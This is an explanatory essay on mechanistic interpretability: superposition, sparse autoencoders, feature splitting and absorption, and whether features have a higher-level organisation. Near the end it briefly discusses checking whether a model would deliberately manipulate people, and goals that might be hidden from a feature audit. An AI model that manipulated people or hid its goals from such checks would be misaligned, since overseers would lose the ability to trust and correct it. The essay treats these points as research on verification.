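# Meta-organisation of features: can a second level of structure make a million-feature network comprehensible?

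## What are features, and why does a network have so many?

A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from millions or billions of numerical weights. A training process adjusts the weights until the outputs are good, so nobody writes the finished algorithm, and people can't understand it just by looking at the weights. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to recover the algorithm by breaking the network's internal activity into parts a person can understand, called features, and working out how they interact. In a language model, a network that predicts the next piece of a text, one feature may become active on Arabic script, another on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, and another on code with a security flaw.

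Researchers have extracted tens of millions of features from single models, far more than anyone could study one at a time. In 2023 Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher and co-founder of Anthropic, argued that people could understand a whole network only if its features were themselves organised in some way. He called this second level of structure meta-organisation. Judging the idea requires knowing what a feature is and why networks have so many.

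### Features as directions

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At every layer, each token has a list of numbers called activations. The list is usually 768 to 8,192 numbers long (Guha 2026, *Representational Capacity*). A list of 4,096 numbers gives the coordinates of a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. This space is called activation space. It contains every combination of values the layer's activations could take, with one dimension per neuron or channel.

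Some neurons stand for one thing, especially in image-recognition networks, where researchers have found neurons that respond to curves. In language models, most neurons respond to several things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. If most of a network's neurons are polysemantic, we can't understand the network by reading it one neuron at a time.

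Directions do better. A direction in activation space is a fixed mixture of neurons, and the idea that mixtures carry meaning goes back to word embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for single words. Take the vector for "king", subtract "man", add "woman", and the result lands near "queen". (Near, not on. When Guha tried the sum on a language model's embeddings, "queen" was among the forty closest vectors but not at the top.)

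The linear representation hypothesis turns this observation into a general claim. In the version that Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) gave in *Toy Models of Superposition*, each feature has its own direction, and the activation vector is the sum of the directions of all the features present, each multiplied by how strongly it is present:

x = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_M d_M

Here x is the activation vector, dᵢ is the direction of feature i, and zᵢ is its strength, which is zero for most features on any given input. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) illustrates this with the headline "Djokovic Overwhelms Nadal for the Wimbledon Title". The nonzero terms would include features for tennis, each player, championship matches, events in England and decisive victories. The computation that sets the strengths can be arbitrarily complicated, but the last step, from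 strengths to activations, has to be a plain sum.

In a note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Olah narrowed the hypothesis to two properties: features combine by addition, and a more intense feature gives a longer vector in the same direction. He was willing to drop the claim that every feature is one-dimensional, since some concepts may occupy a curved shape (a feature manifold) instead of a line.

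There is decent evidence for the linear hypothesis. Weighted sums of activations are enough to identify many properties of a text, and adding a chosen vector to the activations often changes a model's output in the expected way. But the hypothesis is hard to test because, as Elhage and colleagues acknowledge, whether a representation counts as linear depends on what one takes the features to be. Bricken and colleagues describe a network whose features did not seem to be directions to the group that first studied it, but Neel Nanda and colleagues then found another interpretation in which they were. This could be a success for the hypothesis or a sign of how hard it would be to refute. Most research on features treats the hypothesis as a working assumption, which seems right.

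### Superposition

A network can store more features in a layer than the layer has dimensions by giving them directions that overlap, which is called superposition. If the directions had to be perpendicular, a layer with 4,096 dimensions could hold at most 4,096 features.

For example, three arrows of length 1 in a plane, drawn from the origin 120 degrees apart, can represent three features, A, B and C. Projecting the activation vector onto an arrow gives a reading of that feature's strength. If only A is active, at strength 1, the projection onto A is correctly 1, but the projections onto B and C are both −½, an error called interference. Networks routinely apply a function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Here it removes the interference completely, leaving readings of 1, 0 and 0.

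When A and B are active together, their sum points halfway between them, and the readings after the ReLU are ½, ½ and 0, so the right features show up at the wrong strengths. When all three are active, the arrows cancel and every reading is zero. The arrangement therefore works well only if the features are rarely active together. If each is active on one input in a hundred, independently of the others, two or more are active together on about three inputs in ten thousand, so adding the third feature rarely causes errors.

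Elhage and colleagues showed that networks can learn such arrangements in training without being designed to. They trained toy networks to compress a list of artificial features into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct the list. A network with two dimensions for five usually active features stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. As the features became rarer, the networks began to store extra ones in overlapping directions, at first in pairs pointing opposite ways. An otherwise identical network without the ReLU never did this, however rare the features were. The researchers thought it very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

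Three arrows in a plane overlap a lot, but in thousands of dimensions there is far more room, because two directions picked at random are almost perpendicular. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) shows that a layer can hold m features with on the order of k² log m neurons, if at most k features are active at once and a weighted sum of the activations must recover each one to within a small error. Because m is inside the logarithm, the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, provided k stays small. About k log(m/k) neurons would be enough if any decoding method were allowed, but a network's next layer starts by taking weighted sums, so the stricter requirement is the relevant one.

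The geometry permits enormous numbers of features, but it is harder to determine how much of this room real models use. Guha measured the overlap between token embeddings in dozens of open models and used it to estimate how much accidental overlap each model tolerates. On a scale where 1 means identical directions, the estimate was below 0.1 for one group of mostly larger models. It was above 0.2 for another group of mostly smaller models, which is too much overlap for the embeddings to count as nearly perpendicular. The number of features that could fit changes exponentially with this tolerance, and it is a hypothesis that estimates from embeddings also apply to features.

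A network needs many features because text covers a vast number of people, places, topics and grammatical situations. Any one passage involves very few of them, and this combination of variety and sparsity makes superposition useful.

Bricken and colleagues spent considerable time trying to train networks without polysemantic neurons, but gave up for a reason they illustrate with a single neuron that is either on or off. In their example, four situations A, B, C and D are equally likely, and each is followed by a different token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts A's token perfectly and guesses among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it fires for both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.7. The polysemantic neuron has the lower loss, so training favours it even without superposition.

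### How a sparse autoencoder recovers features

Finding the features means working out which few directions, from a much larger set, add up to a given few thousand activations, without knowing the directions in advance. Many combinations would fit. Assuming that few features are active at once makes the problem solvable, but finding an exact solution is still computationally intractable in general. The usual approximation is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Bricken and colleagues saw the SAE's limited power as an advantage, because a stronger algorithm might recover features that the original network cannot use.

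Researchers first run the model over a large body of text and save the activations at one layer. Bricken and colleagues used 8 billion samples. The SAE then processes each saved vector x in two steps. The formulas here follow *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), with simpler notation.

The encoder computes a strength for every feature in the dictionary. It multiplies x by a learned vector eᵢ, adds a learned offset bᵢ, and sets negative results to zero:

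fᵢ(x) = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

The decoder rebuilds the activations from those strengths. Each feature has a learned decoder direction dᵢ, the vector it adds when active, and c is a constant:

x̂ = c + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Training adjusts all the learned quantities to make the following loss small, averaged over the samples:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises every active feature in proportion to its strength, which pushes most strengths to zero, and λ sets the penalty's weight. The penalty includes the length ‖dᵢ‖ because training could otherwise shrink every fᵢ and lengthen every dᵢ to match, which would reduce the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

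Newer SAEs control sparsity more directly. A TopK SAE keeps only the K largest strengths, while a JumpReLU SAE zeroes any strength below a threshold it learns for each feature (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, *Gemma Scope 2*, 2025). Both make it easier to decide which features are active separately from how strong they are. *Gemma Scope 2* also calls the SAE's units "latents", to distinguish them from the features the network supposedly contains. Most authors write "feature" for both, which makes it easy to forget that the match between the two is an assumption.

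The loss doesn't refer to meaning, so people or other language models label the features after training by looking at the texts on which each is most active. Templeton and colleagues found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet whose strongest activations were nearly all on references to the Golden Gate Bridge. Other landmarks and similar bridges activated it more weakly. It also responded to pictures of the bridge, although the SAE was trained only on activations from text.

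Intervening on a feature is a stronger test than labelling it. The Qwen Team's *Qwen-Scope* (2026) describes a model that answered an English prompt partly in Chinese. Researchers found a highly active Chinese-language feature and suppressed it, and the Chinese disappeared while the English answer remained. The case was hand-picked, but it shows that some features affect what the model writes.

A transcoder has the same two parts as an SAE but a different target. Each layer of a language model contains a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block of neurons that transforms each token's activations separately. The transcoder takes the MLP's input and learns to predict its output, again as a sum of a few features. It approximates a step of the computation, whereas an SAE only describes the activations at one point. This removes the MLP's nonlinearity from the path between one layer's features and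 the next's. If researchers also freeze the model's attention patterns, which govern how information moves between tokens, one feature's direct effect on another is its strength times a fixed weight. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) extended the design to cross-layer transcoders, whose features read from one layer and contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. When the largest of these replaced the MLPs of a small 18-layer model, the model's top next-token prediction matched the original's on half of a set of test prompts that excluded easy cases.

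### How many features researchers have found

In October 2023 Bricken and colleagues split a layer of 512 neurons into as many as 131,072 features. Seven months later Templeton and colleagues reported three dictionaries of features for the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. The dictionaries held about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. In each one, fewer than 300 features were active on a token on average, and the activations reconstructed from them accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the original activations.

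The larger dictionaries have far fewer working features than their sizes suggest, because many of their features were dead, meaning that they were never active in a sample of ten million tokens. Roughly 2% of features were dead in the smallest dictionary, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest, which leaves about 1 million, 2.7 million and 12 million working features. The largest dictionary is about eight times the size of the middle one but has only a little over four times as many working features. Some of that increase may come from feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary replaces one feature with several narrower ones.

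| Source | Network | Features | Active per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Templeton and colleagues | Claude 3 Sonnet | up to 34 million in one layer | under 300 |
| Ameisen and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | up to 30 million across all layers (transcoder) | about 100 |
| McDougall and colleagues | Gemma 3, five sizes up to 27 billion parameters | up to 256,000 in every layer, 1 million in four chosen layers | 10 to 150 |
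| *Qwen-Scope* | seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models | 32,000 to 128,000 in every layer | 50 or 100 |

The Gemma and Qwen releases were broader, with a dictionary for every layer of several models. One Qwen3 model has 48 layers with 128,000 features each, or roughly six million altogether. McDougall and colleagues found that dictionaries for different layers often contain near-duplicates, so the number of distinct concepts is smaller. Researchers have also trained SAEs on much bigger networks. *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes how Goodfire, an interpretability company, trained one on 3 billion activations from Kimi K2 Thinking, a model with a trillion parameters.

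Everyday research uses smaller dictionaries. The SAEs in *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) have between ten thousand and a few hundred thousand features, with at most hundreds active at once. Memory limits dictionary size, but less than it used to. In *How far can you quantize sparse autoencoder training?*, chanind-goodfire reports training a dictionary of 1,048,576 features on a single GPU. Google DeepMind's interpretability team also wrote in *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* that it had deprioritised fundamental research on tools like SAEs, even as it released a large new set of them. Anthropic still uses such tools to study its models' behaviour, but the volume of output is a nuisance. Even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of feature activations to interpret, according to Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026).

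### The features nobody has seen

All of these dictionaries are probably far from complete. In a second note in the 2024 *Circuits Updates*, Olah considered a dictionary with 13 million features. It had features for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods, but none for anything as specific as the small coffee shops and street intersections that Claude could discuss. Olah reckoned that each neighbourhood has at least a hundred such businesses, streets and parks, which suggests at least a hundred times as many features, or more than a billion.

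This is a rough estimate from an informal note, and its weakness is that a model could answer questions about a coffee shop without having a feature for that shop. It might combine features for the street, the neighbourhood and the type of business, much as a language with words for "tree" and "sidewalk" needs no extra word for a tree beside a sidewalk (the example is from Peng and colleagues, who use it to make a different point). But a shop's name and address are arbitrary facts, which the model can't work out from general features alone. Templeton and colleagues also observed that the rarer a concept is in the data, the larger the dictionary has to be before a feature for it appears. A great many rare features therefore seem likely, though the factor of a hundred is a guess.

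Olah compared these rare features to dark matter because they may make up most of what a network contains, yet are nearly invisible. Because each one is so seldom active, it is hard to detect and matters less than a common feature. Below some frequency, features may be impossible to find in practice without a form of dictionary learning that is orders of magnitude more efficient. Olah thought such a method was conceivable but very uncertain.

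## Why would a complete list of features not be enough?

Suppose researchers solved the problem of rare features and could list every feature in a large language model, each with an accurate label. Olah (2023) argued in *Interpretability Dreams* that they might still not understand the model, because the list could be too long for anyone to take in. The list would also leave out how the features work together, which is arguably a bigger problem than its length.

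### Olah's argument

Nobody can understand a network by checking what it does at every point in its activation space, because there are too many points. If each of a layer's 4,096 dimensions had only two settings, high and low, the layer could be in 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ states, a number with 1,234 digits. Each extra dimension doubles the count, so the volume of the space grows exponentially.

Olah (2022) argued in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* that even if we consider only the states produced by real inputs, which fill a small part of the space, that part must still have a great many dimensions. In any photograph, for example, any object could be entering the frame from any side. Researchers can avoid the problem by studying toy networks, or by asking only how a network behaves near one input, but neither approach explains how a large network behaves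 in general.

Computer memory also has an astronomical number of possible states, and programmers cope by dividing it into variables and thinking about each one separately. Features are supposed to let researchers do the same with activations.

Herbert Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), a paper on what different kinds of complex systems have in common, gives an example of how much effort can be saved by solving a problem one part at a time. A safe has ten dials with a hundred settings each, giving 100¹⁰ combinations. A burglar who tries them blindly needs about fifty billion billion attempts on average. If the safe is faulty and each dial clicks at its correct setting, the burglar can solve the dials one at a time in about 500 attempts, because the possibilities add up across the dials instead of multiplying.

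*Interpretability as Compression* (2024), a paper on how to judge sparse autoencoders, calls the corresponding condition for features independent additivity. It requires that understanding each feature separately be enough to understand the features together. The length of the whole explanation is then the sum of the lengths of the explanations for each feature.

At a minute per feature, one person would need about eight years of full-time work to read a list of a million features, and about eight thousand years for the billion or more that Olah's coffee-shop estimate suggests. A team could share the work, and language models can write the labels, but then no one would have read more than a small fraction of the list.

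Olah therefore wrote that "our hope needs to be" that the features are themselves organised. That structure could make the features manageable, just as features would make activation space manageable.

This claim about what people would need is not by itself a reason to think that networks have it. Features might have no useful organisation, in which case people may never understand large networks as wholes. Olah offered some evidence of organisation, including families of related features in vision models and language-model neurons that respond to a particular token in a particular language. But he described the essay's ideas as extremely speculative, and acknowledged that interpretability might have to rely on AI to do the analysis.

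In 2022, Olah held that splitting a network into features made it possible to understand, and that modularity would make this easier. A year later, with far more features than neurons to explain, some larger structure looked necessary to him.

Olah compared an organised network to a large database, whose structure makes it understandable even with a huge number of entries. Someone who knows the columns of a table of ten million customers can read any row without having read the others. Their understanding is modest, since they know how to read the table but not what is in it. A database also has a designer, and usually software that rejects entries that don't fit. A trained network has neither, so we have more reason to expect irregular entries.

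By July 2024 researchers had made a lot of progress on superposition, and understanding a model as a whole had become a more prominent problem. In Anthropic's updates that month, Olah named five remaining hurdles to a mechanistic understanding of neural networks. One was "Zooming Out", or using small-scale knowledge of features and their connections to understand the whole model. He was fairly optimistic, because few people had worked on these hurdles and researchers could make progress on one without first solving the others.

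### How far a rule can shorten the list

Suppose a model has 1,000,000 features, one for each of 10,000 concepts in each of 100 languages. Instead of listing every feature, we could give 100 language labels, 10,000 concept labels, and the rule that every combination of a language and a concept has a feature. This structured description is about a hundredth as long as the full list.

Real features would not follow the rule exactly. If 5% of them are exceptions that need their own entries, the description grows by 50,000 entries to 60,100. It is then about 17 times shorter than the list, instead of 99 times, and more than four-fifths of its entries are exceptions. A shorter rule would barely help, because with 5% exceptions no rule can make the description more than 20 times shorter than the list. With 1% exceptions, this description would be about 50 times shorter, and with 20%, less than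 five times.

It is also much easier to estimate how many exceptions there are than to find them all. Checking a few thousand features at random would give a good estimate of the rate, but finding all 50,000 exceptions means checking all million features, unless someone discovers another rule that predicts where this one fails. That could be a serious problem for safety work, because the feature someone is worried about may well be an exception.

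A network has a short description only if it contains enough repetition. Simon gave the example of an 8-by-8 array of letters with repeated blocks, whose 64 letters can be described with 35 symbols. If no part of a structure can be inferred from any other part, its simplest description is the structure itself.

Repetition isn't enough either, since it may have nothing to do with meaning. The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, imagines printing every English word on its own sheet of paper and cutting each sheet into ten columns. Many of the columns would be identical, so one column could help to rebuild many different words. But the columns would reflect the font and page layout, not what the words mean. Grindrod uses the example to argue that SAE features need not be the components of word meanings just because they add up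 to the right activations. The same objection applies to rules about features, because a rule can shorten the list without corresponding to anything the network uses.

### What a list leaves out

Grindrod complains that an SAE produces a flat dictionary, with little to indicate how its features are related. Five features picked at random from the earliest layer of a Gemma model had labels about salt, legal or formal statements, roofs, bonuses and air conditioning. The labels might all be accurate without explaining how the model works.

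The problem remains even when all the features are relevant to the same word. Grindrod looked at the word "growing" in the third sentence of *Moby Dick*, using the dictionary that Bricken and colleagues made for a one-layer model. Only four features were noticeably active: one for forms of "grow", one for words ending in "-ing", one for words that tend to come before "me" or "myself", and one for verbs involving the body. All four sensibly describe the word's role in the sentence, but nobody could work out from them how the model predicts the next word.

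Olah made a similar point about programs in 2022. A reader can't understand a line of code such as y = x + 5 without knowing what x and y represent, which depends on how the rest of the program uses them. A complete list of features is like a list of variable names without the code that uses them.

There are also far more connections than features. A million features form about 5×10¹¹ pairs. If the features fall into 1,000 blocks of 1,000, each block contains 499,500 pairs, and all the blocks together contain about 5×10⁸. Treating each block as a single unit adds only 499,500 pairs of blocks. Someone who could ignore the detailed connections between blocks would therefore have about a thousandth as many pairs to consider.

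Half a billion pairs is still too many for a person to study, but the structure could have more than one extra level. If the features formed groups of ten, those groups formed larger groups of ten, and so on up to the whole model, there would be 111,111 groups with 45 pairs in each, or about five million pairs in total. A person could plausibly study any one group in an afternoon.

### When it is safe to ignore the connections between groups

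Dividing a million features into 1,000 blocks saves effort only by setting aside the details of 99.9% of the feature pairs. Simon's idea of near-decomposability gives a condition under which this is safe.

He illustrated it with a building whose outer walls let no heat through. Well-insulating walls separate the rooms, and poorly insulating partitions divide each room into cubicles. The cubicles start at different temperatures. After a few hours, the cubicles within each room have nearly the same temperature, but the rooms still differ. After a few days, the rooms have evened out too. In a table of how fast heat flows between every pair of cubicles, only pairs in the same room have large numbers, and every other number is zero or very small. A system with a table like this is nearly decomposable.

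In the short run, each room behaves almost independently of the others. In the long run, it depends on them only in aggregate, so one thermometer per room is enough to describe what happens in the building. An observer can therefore ignore the connections between rooms over the short run and replace them with averages over the long run. A model that dropped them completely would wrongly predict that the rooms stay at different temperatures forever. *Near decomposability of complex networks based on Simon's theory of complexity architecture* (2025) includes the same qualification, that interactions between subsystems must still appear in aggregate at the level above, even when they are negligible next to the interactions inside them.

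Checking that each connection between blocks is weak isn't enough, because many weak connections can add up to a large influence. With 1,000 blocks of 1,000 features, each feature has 999 neighbours in its own block and 999,000 features outside it. Suppose all features are equally active, connections inside a block have strength 1, and connections between blocks have strength ε. If every connection pushes in the same direction, the outside features have as much influence as the inside ones when ε is only 0.001. If the signs are random, most of the influence cancels out, and ε has to reach about 0.03 for the two to be equal. At ε = 0.01, then, the outside features could have ten times as much influence as the inside ones or only about a third as much, depending on the signs.

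Some features may not fit into any block. Simon described economies as nearly decomposable except for consumption, which has strong links to most other parts of the economy. Language models probably have features like this, since the language of a text and the grammatical role of a word matter whatever the text is about. A useful map of blocks might have to treat such features separately.

The heat example also differs from a neural network in that Simon's result is for systems where the same flow rates apply over and over. A language model applies different weights at each layer, with nonlinear steps in between, so it has no exact counterpart to the short run and the long run. By analogy, weak connections might matter little over a few layers and more over many layers or a long stretch of text, but this would need testing.

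*On Reverse Engineering in the Cognitive and Brain Sciences* (2012) describes the same idea, near-decomposability, as a fundamental assumption of those fields, since it lets scientists study components in isolation and then combine what they have learned. The paper treats decomposability as a matter of degree. For a neural network, the useful question is probably how much error a given division into blocks introduces, which researchers can measure.

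### Is there a reason to expect such structure?

Simon pointed out that only a tiny fraction of the systems one could imagine are nearly decomposable. But he thought such systems were common in nature, and explained why with a story about two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose customers keep interrupting them. Both make watches with a thousand parts. Hora builds stable subassemblies of about ten parts, so he loses little work at each interruption, while Tempus's unfinished watches fall apart whenever he puts them down. Simon estimated that if the chance of an interruption is one in a hundred each time a part is added, Tempus takes about four thousand times as long as Hora to finish a watch. Complex things should therefore appear much sooner if they can form from stable parts.

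I don't think much of this carries over to neural networks.

Subassemblies are valuable to Hora because they save him from starting again from loose parts. Training adjusts all the weights together and never has to start again, so this advantage doesn't apply to it. Olah gave a different reason for optimism. He argued that organisation should emerge from the weights as long as features connect more strongly to related features than to unrelated ones. That is plausible, but it comes close to assuming the organisation it is meant to explain.

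Simon also suggested that if some important systems are complex without being hierarchic, people may largely fail to observe or understand them. He left open how far the world is hierarchic, and how far it only looks that way because people miss the rest. Researchers looking for meta-organisation face the same uncertainty when they find tidy groups of features, because they may have missed whatever lies outside the groups.

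### Do the groups have to be independent?

Groups of features can make the list much shorter without being independent of the rest of the model. In the example of 100 languages, the French feature for "dog" belongs with the other French features, and also with the features for "dog" in the other 99 languages. Neither group is independent, but the rule that relates them makes the list about a hundred times shorter. Olah's idea of repeating the escape one level up suggests that groups should be about as separable as features were meant to be, which is too strict. Independence matters when someone wants to study one group's computation without studying everything else.

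Strong connections between groups are still tolerable if they are regular. Olah noted that in vision models the weights between families of features follow the same pattern as the families themselves. Suppose the connections among the 10,000 French features were the same as those among their counterparts in every other language. Researchers could work out about 5×10⁷ pairs for French and reuse the results, instead of studying 5×10⁹ pairs across all the languages. Sorting features into groups would therefore not make a network easy to understand unless the connections between groups were either weak in aggregate or predictable from a rule.

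### Smith's objection

Features may also be the wrong things to organise. Lewis Smith's *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024) questions whether cataloguing features is a good way to understand a network. (Smith worked on interpretability at Google DeepMind but was writing in a personal capacity.) The strong feature hypothesis is roughly that a network's whole computation consists of operations on linear features, each with a single meaning that a person could grasp. If it were true, a large enough catalogue would describe the network completely. Smith accepts that networks represent many things as directions, but doubts that these account for all of a network's computation.

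One problem is that a list of features can always get longer without explaining the network any better. Suppose a network represents coloured shapes using three features for colour and three for shape. A large dictionary might learn nine features, one for each combination, which would hide the fact that the network represents colour and shape separately. Smith compares this to a Jorge Luis Borges story in which a character gives every number its own name and can't see that this is the opposite of a number system.

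The same thing could happen with 100 languages and 10,000 concepts. The network might use only 10,100 features, one for each language and each concept, and the million combinations might appear only because the dictionary was large enough to hold them. The apparent second level of structure would then be the first level, which the dictionary had obscured.

Labels can also explain less than they seem to. If we know that a network has a feature for Arabic, we still don't know whether it recognises Arabic by the alphabet alone or also by the grammar. Some variables may have no meaning in terms of the input or output, like the counter a program uses to keep its place in a loop. Smith studied Pythia, a family of small open language models, and found features that seemed to track whether a noun was singular or plural in one circuit, although the texts that most strongly activated them suggested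 a narrower role. Smith concludes that a feature's meaning is its use in the network, and that this use may vary between contexts.

The most serious objection for safety is that a network might do something without any feature that represents it. Smith takes this idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who called such representations tacit. AlphaZero, a chess program, may choose a move because a long search through later positions favoured it, and the reason may not be written down anywhere in the program. Many animals behave roughly as if they were trying to spread their genes, although nothing in them represents that goal.

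Olah had suggested that a complete set of features could help to show that a model would never, for example, deliberately manipulate people, though he called this idea vague and highly speculative. Testing can't cover every possible input, but a list of features would give researchers something finite to check. If goals can be tacit, however, researchers could check every feature, find nothing alarming, and still be wrong about the model. This objection is much weaker against people who only want examples of worrying behaviour, as Smith acknowledges, because finding one dangerous feature is informative even if the list is incomplete.

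The best reply is that interpretability can go beyond listing features. Grindrod describes attribution graphs, which trace how features influence one another as a model responds to a prompt. For the prompt "The capital of the state that contains Dallas is", the graph shows features for capitals and states, then a Texas feature that makes the model more likely to answer "Austin". Researchers can judge what the Texas feature means partly by its effects, as Smith wants.

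Tacit goals are harder to deal with, but something in the network must still carry them out. If the features and their connections capture the computation, a search or a goal should be visible as a pattern across many features, even when no single feature stands for it. If so, Smith's objection to lists is also a reason to look for larger structure.

The reply depends on the features capturing the computation, but current dictionaries, including cross-layer transcoders, capture only part of it. Any pattern among a dictionary's features will leave out whatever the dictionary missed.

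In a later review of the essay, Smith wished it had been more confident and argued that the strong hypothesis leads to a regress, because if a network understands a concept by activating a feature for it, something must explain how the feature understands it. This seems right as a criticism of treating labels as explanations, but it is a weaker objection to the view that features are useful units of computation whatever they mean, which Smith also considers more defensible. Smith now sees SAEs as useful approximations and exploratory tools, and doubts that they reveal a network's true variables. An approximate set of features could still have a useful organisation, but researchers would have to check whether that organisation belongs to the network or to the dictionary.

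## Are features stable enough to be organised?

Groups of features can be part of a network's structure only if the features themselves are. If a researcher trains a second SAE on the same network, with more features or different random starting weights, and gets substantially different features, a pattern among the first SAE's features may come from that SAE rather than the network. Features do differ between SAEs, and researchers have begun to work out which ones they can rely on.

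### One feature becomes several

Bricken and colleagues observed feature splitting in their features for base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. Their dictionary of 512 features had one base64 feature. The dictionary of 4,096 had three. One responded more to letters, another responded more to digits, and the third responded to base64 that encoded readable text, which the researchers discovered only after decoding the strings. The dictionary of 16,384 had many more base64 features.

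Splits like this needn't cause trouble. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) reports one feature for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another for tokens that start with a capital "L". Both are easy to label, and whether the pair or a single feature is more useful depends on the purpose. But splitting can make the list of features very long. One of Bricken and colleagues' larger dictionaries had over a hundred features that responded mainly to the word "the" in different contexts.

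Bricken and colleagues found that features could merge as well as split between one dictionary and the next larger one, so splitting also doesn't arrange the features in a neat tree.

### General features with holes in them

Feature absorption is more damaging. A general feature fails to fire on some inputs because a more specific feature has taken over its role there. In a dictionary for Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, Chanin and colleagues found a feature that seemed to mean "starts with S". It fired on most such tokens but not on "short". A feature for the word "short" fired instead, and its decoder direction included some of the "starts with S" direction. Switching off the "short" feature hurt the model's ability to name the word's first letter far more than switching off any other feature. It had no significant effect if the researchers first removed the "starts with S" component from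 the feature.

The sparsity penalty rewards this arrangement. Let a and b be perpendicular directions of length 1 for "starts with S" and "short", and suppose that both are present at strength 1 whenever the word "short" appears. If each direction has its own feature, the penalty is 2λ. If the "short" feature instead has decoder direction a + b, which has length √2, it can reconstruct the same activations alone, and the penalty is about 1.41λ. The reconstruction is perfect either way, so the loss is lower when the "starts with S" feature is inactive. A TopK SAE has no such penalty, but absorption frees one of its K places for another feature.

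Chanin and colleagues confirmed the cause of absorption with four artificial features. When the features occurred independently, an SAE recovered all four perfectly. When one could occur only together with another, more general feature, the SAE learned a version of the general feature that didn't fire when the specific one was present. They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and found more of it in larger and sparser dictionaries.

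A feature can therefore look well understood and still have arbitrary exceptions. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for SAEs, gives the example of a "starts with S" feature that fires on 95% of the right tokens and misses the other 5%. A rule that relates such features would need exceptions even if the network had none. It is also unfortunate that absorption depends on one feature implying another, because that is a kind of organisation researchers want to find. (Some newer dictionaries reduce the problem by learning general features separately from specific ones.)

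Training may also go wrong in ways this theory doesn't predict. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, trained SAEs on mixtures of 256 known features in 64 dimensions. None of the 200 main runs recovered the full set, and none merged a pair of features in the way theory predicts for the lowest possible loss. The SAEs reconstructed the data almost perfectly, but most of their directions weren't close to the true ones, and they activated at least ten times too many features. The experiment used the plain ReLU design and had about eight true features active at once, which is crowded for 64 dimensions, but it still shows that good reconstruction is weak evidence that an SAE has found the right features.

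### Breaking features into parts

A meta-SAE is trained on the decoder directions of another SAE, rather than on activations as an ordinary SAE is, so it describes each feature as a sum of a few parts. *Showing SAE Latents Are Not Atomic Using Meta-SAEs* (Bussmann, Pearce and colleagues, 2024) applied one to a dictionary of 49,152 features from GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model. The meta-SAE had one training example per feature and learned 2,304 parts, of which about four were active for each feature.

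A feature for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for science, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and energy, and words starting with a capital E. These parts end up in one feature for much the same reason that absorption occurs. Mentions of Einstein nearly always involve science, fame and Germany, so using one feature that combines them is sparser than using several separate ones.

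The parts were also somewhat useful for changing the model's behaviour. Swapping the whole Tokyo feature for the Paris feature more or less replaces one city with the other. By changing only some of the parts, Bussmann and colleagues could make GPT-2 favour French and the euro for Tokyo while still placing the city in Japan. They tested this informally on a few cities and didn't measure its other effects on the model.

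*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) tested the parts more systematically by giving a language model the descriptions of a feature's parts and asking it to pick the feature from five candidates. The model was right 73% of the time, against 20% for guessing. However, the parts accounted for only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, so they missed much of what distinguishes one feature from another.

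The same researchers also moved features between dictionaries of different sizes, which they called stitching. If adding a feature from a larger dictionary improves a smaller one's reconstruction, the feature carries information missing from the smaller one. If the reconstruction gets worse, the smaller dictionary already had that information, and the reconstruction now includes it twice. Both cases were common. Of the 1,536 features in one dictionary, 657, including one for the phrase "make sure", had no close match in a dictionary of 768. Others resembled several of the smaller dictionary's features at once, as a "blue square" feature would resemble both "blue" and "square".

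Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit breaks down further). Their small dictionaries were incomplete and their large ones contained composite units, so they concluded that no single dictionary size would give a canonical set. They recommend choosing the size to suit the task. The experiments covered only two language models and no very large dictionaries, and did not rule out that some other method could find canonical units.

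Breaking features into parts is different from grouping them. The meta-SAE breaks the Einstein feature into parts such as science and Germany, while a grouping would put it next to comparable features, such as one for Edison. But parts can also define groups, because features that share a part have something in common. With 49,152 features and about four parts each, an average part belongs to about 85 features. Someone who had learned all 2,304 parts could roughly guess the meaning of any feature in the dictionary from its parts.

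That is close to the saving Olah hoped for, but the parts may be a less detailed version of the first level rather than a second level. Leask and colleagues found that the parts closely resembled the features of an ordinary dictionary of similar size. The meta-SAE worked almost as well when they replaced each part with its nearest ordinary feature and retrained the encoder. Bussmann and colleagues don't claim to have found the true atoms, and point out that "Einstein" is sometimes a more useful unit than its parts.

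### Features from a network that has learned nothing

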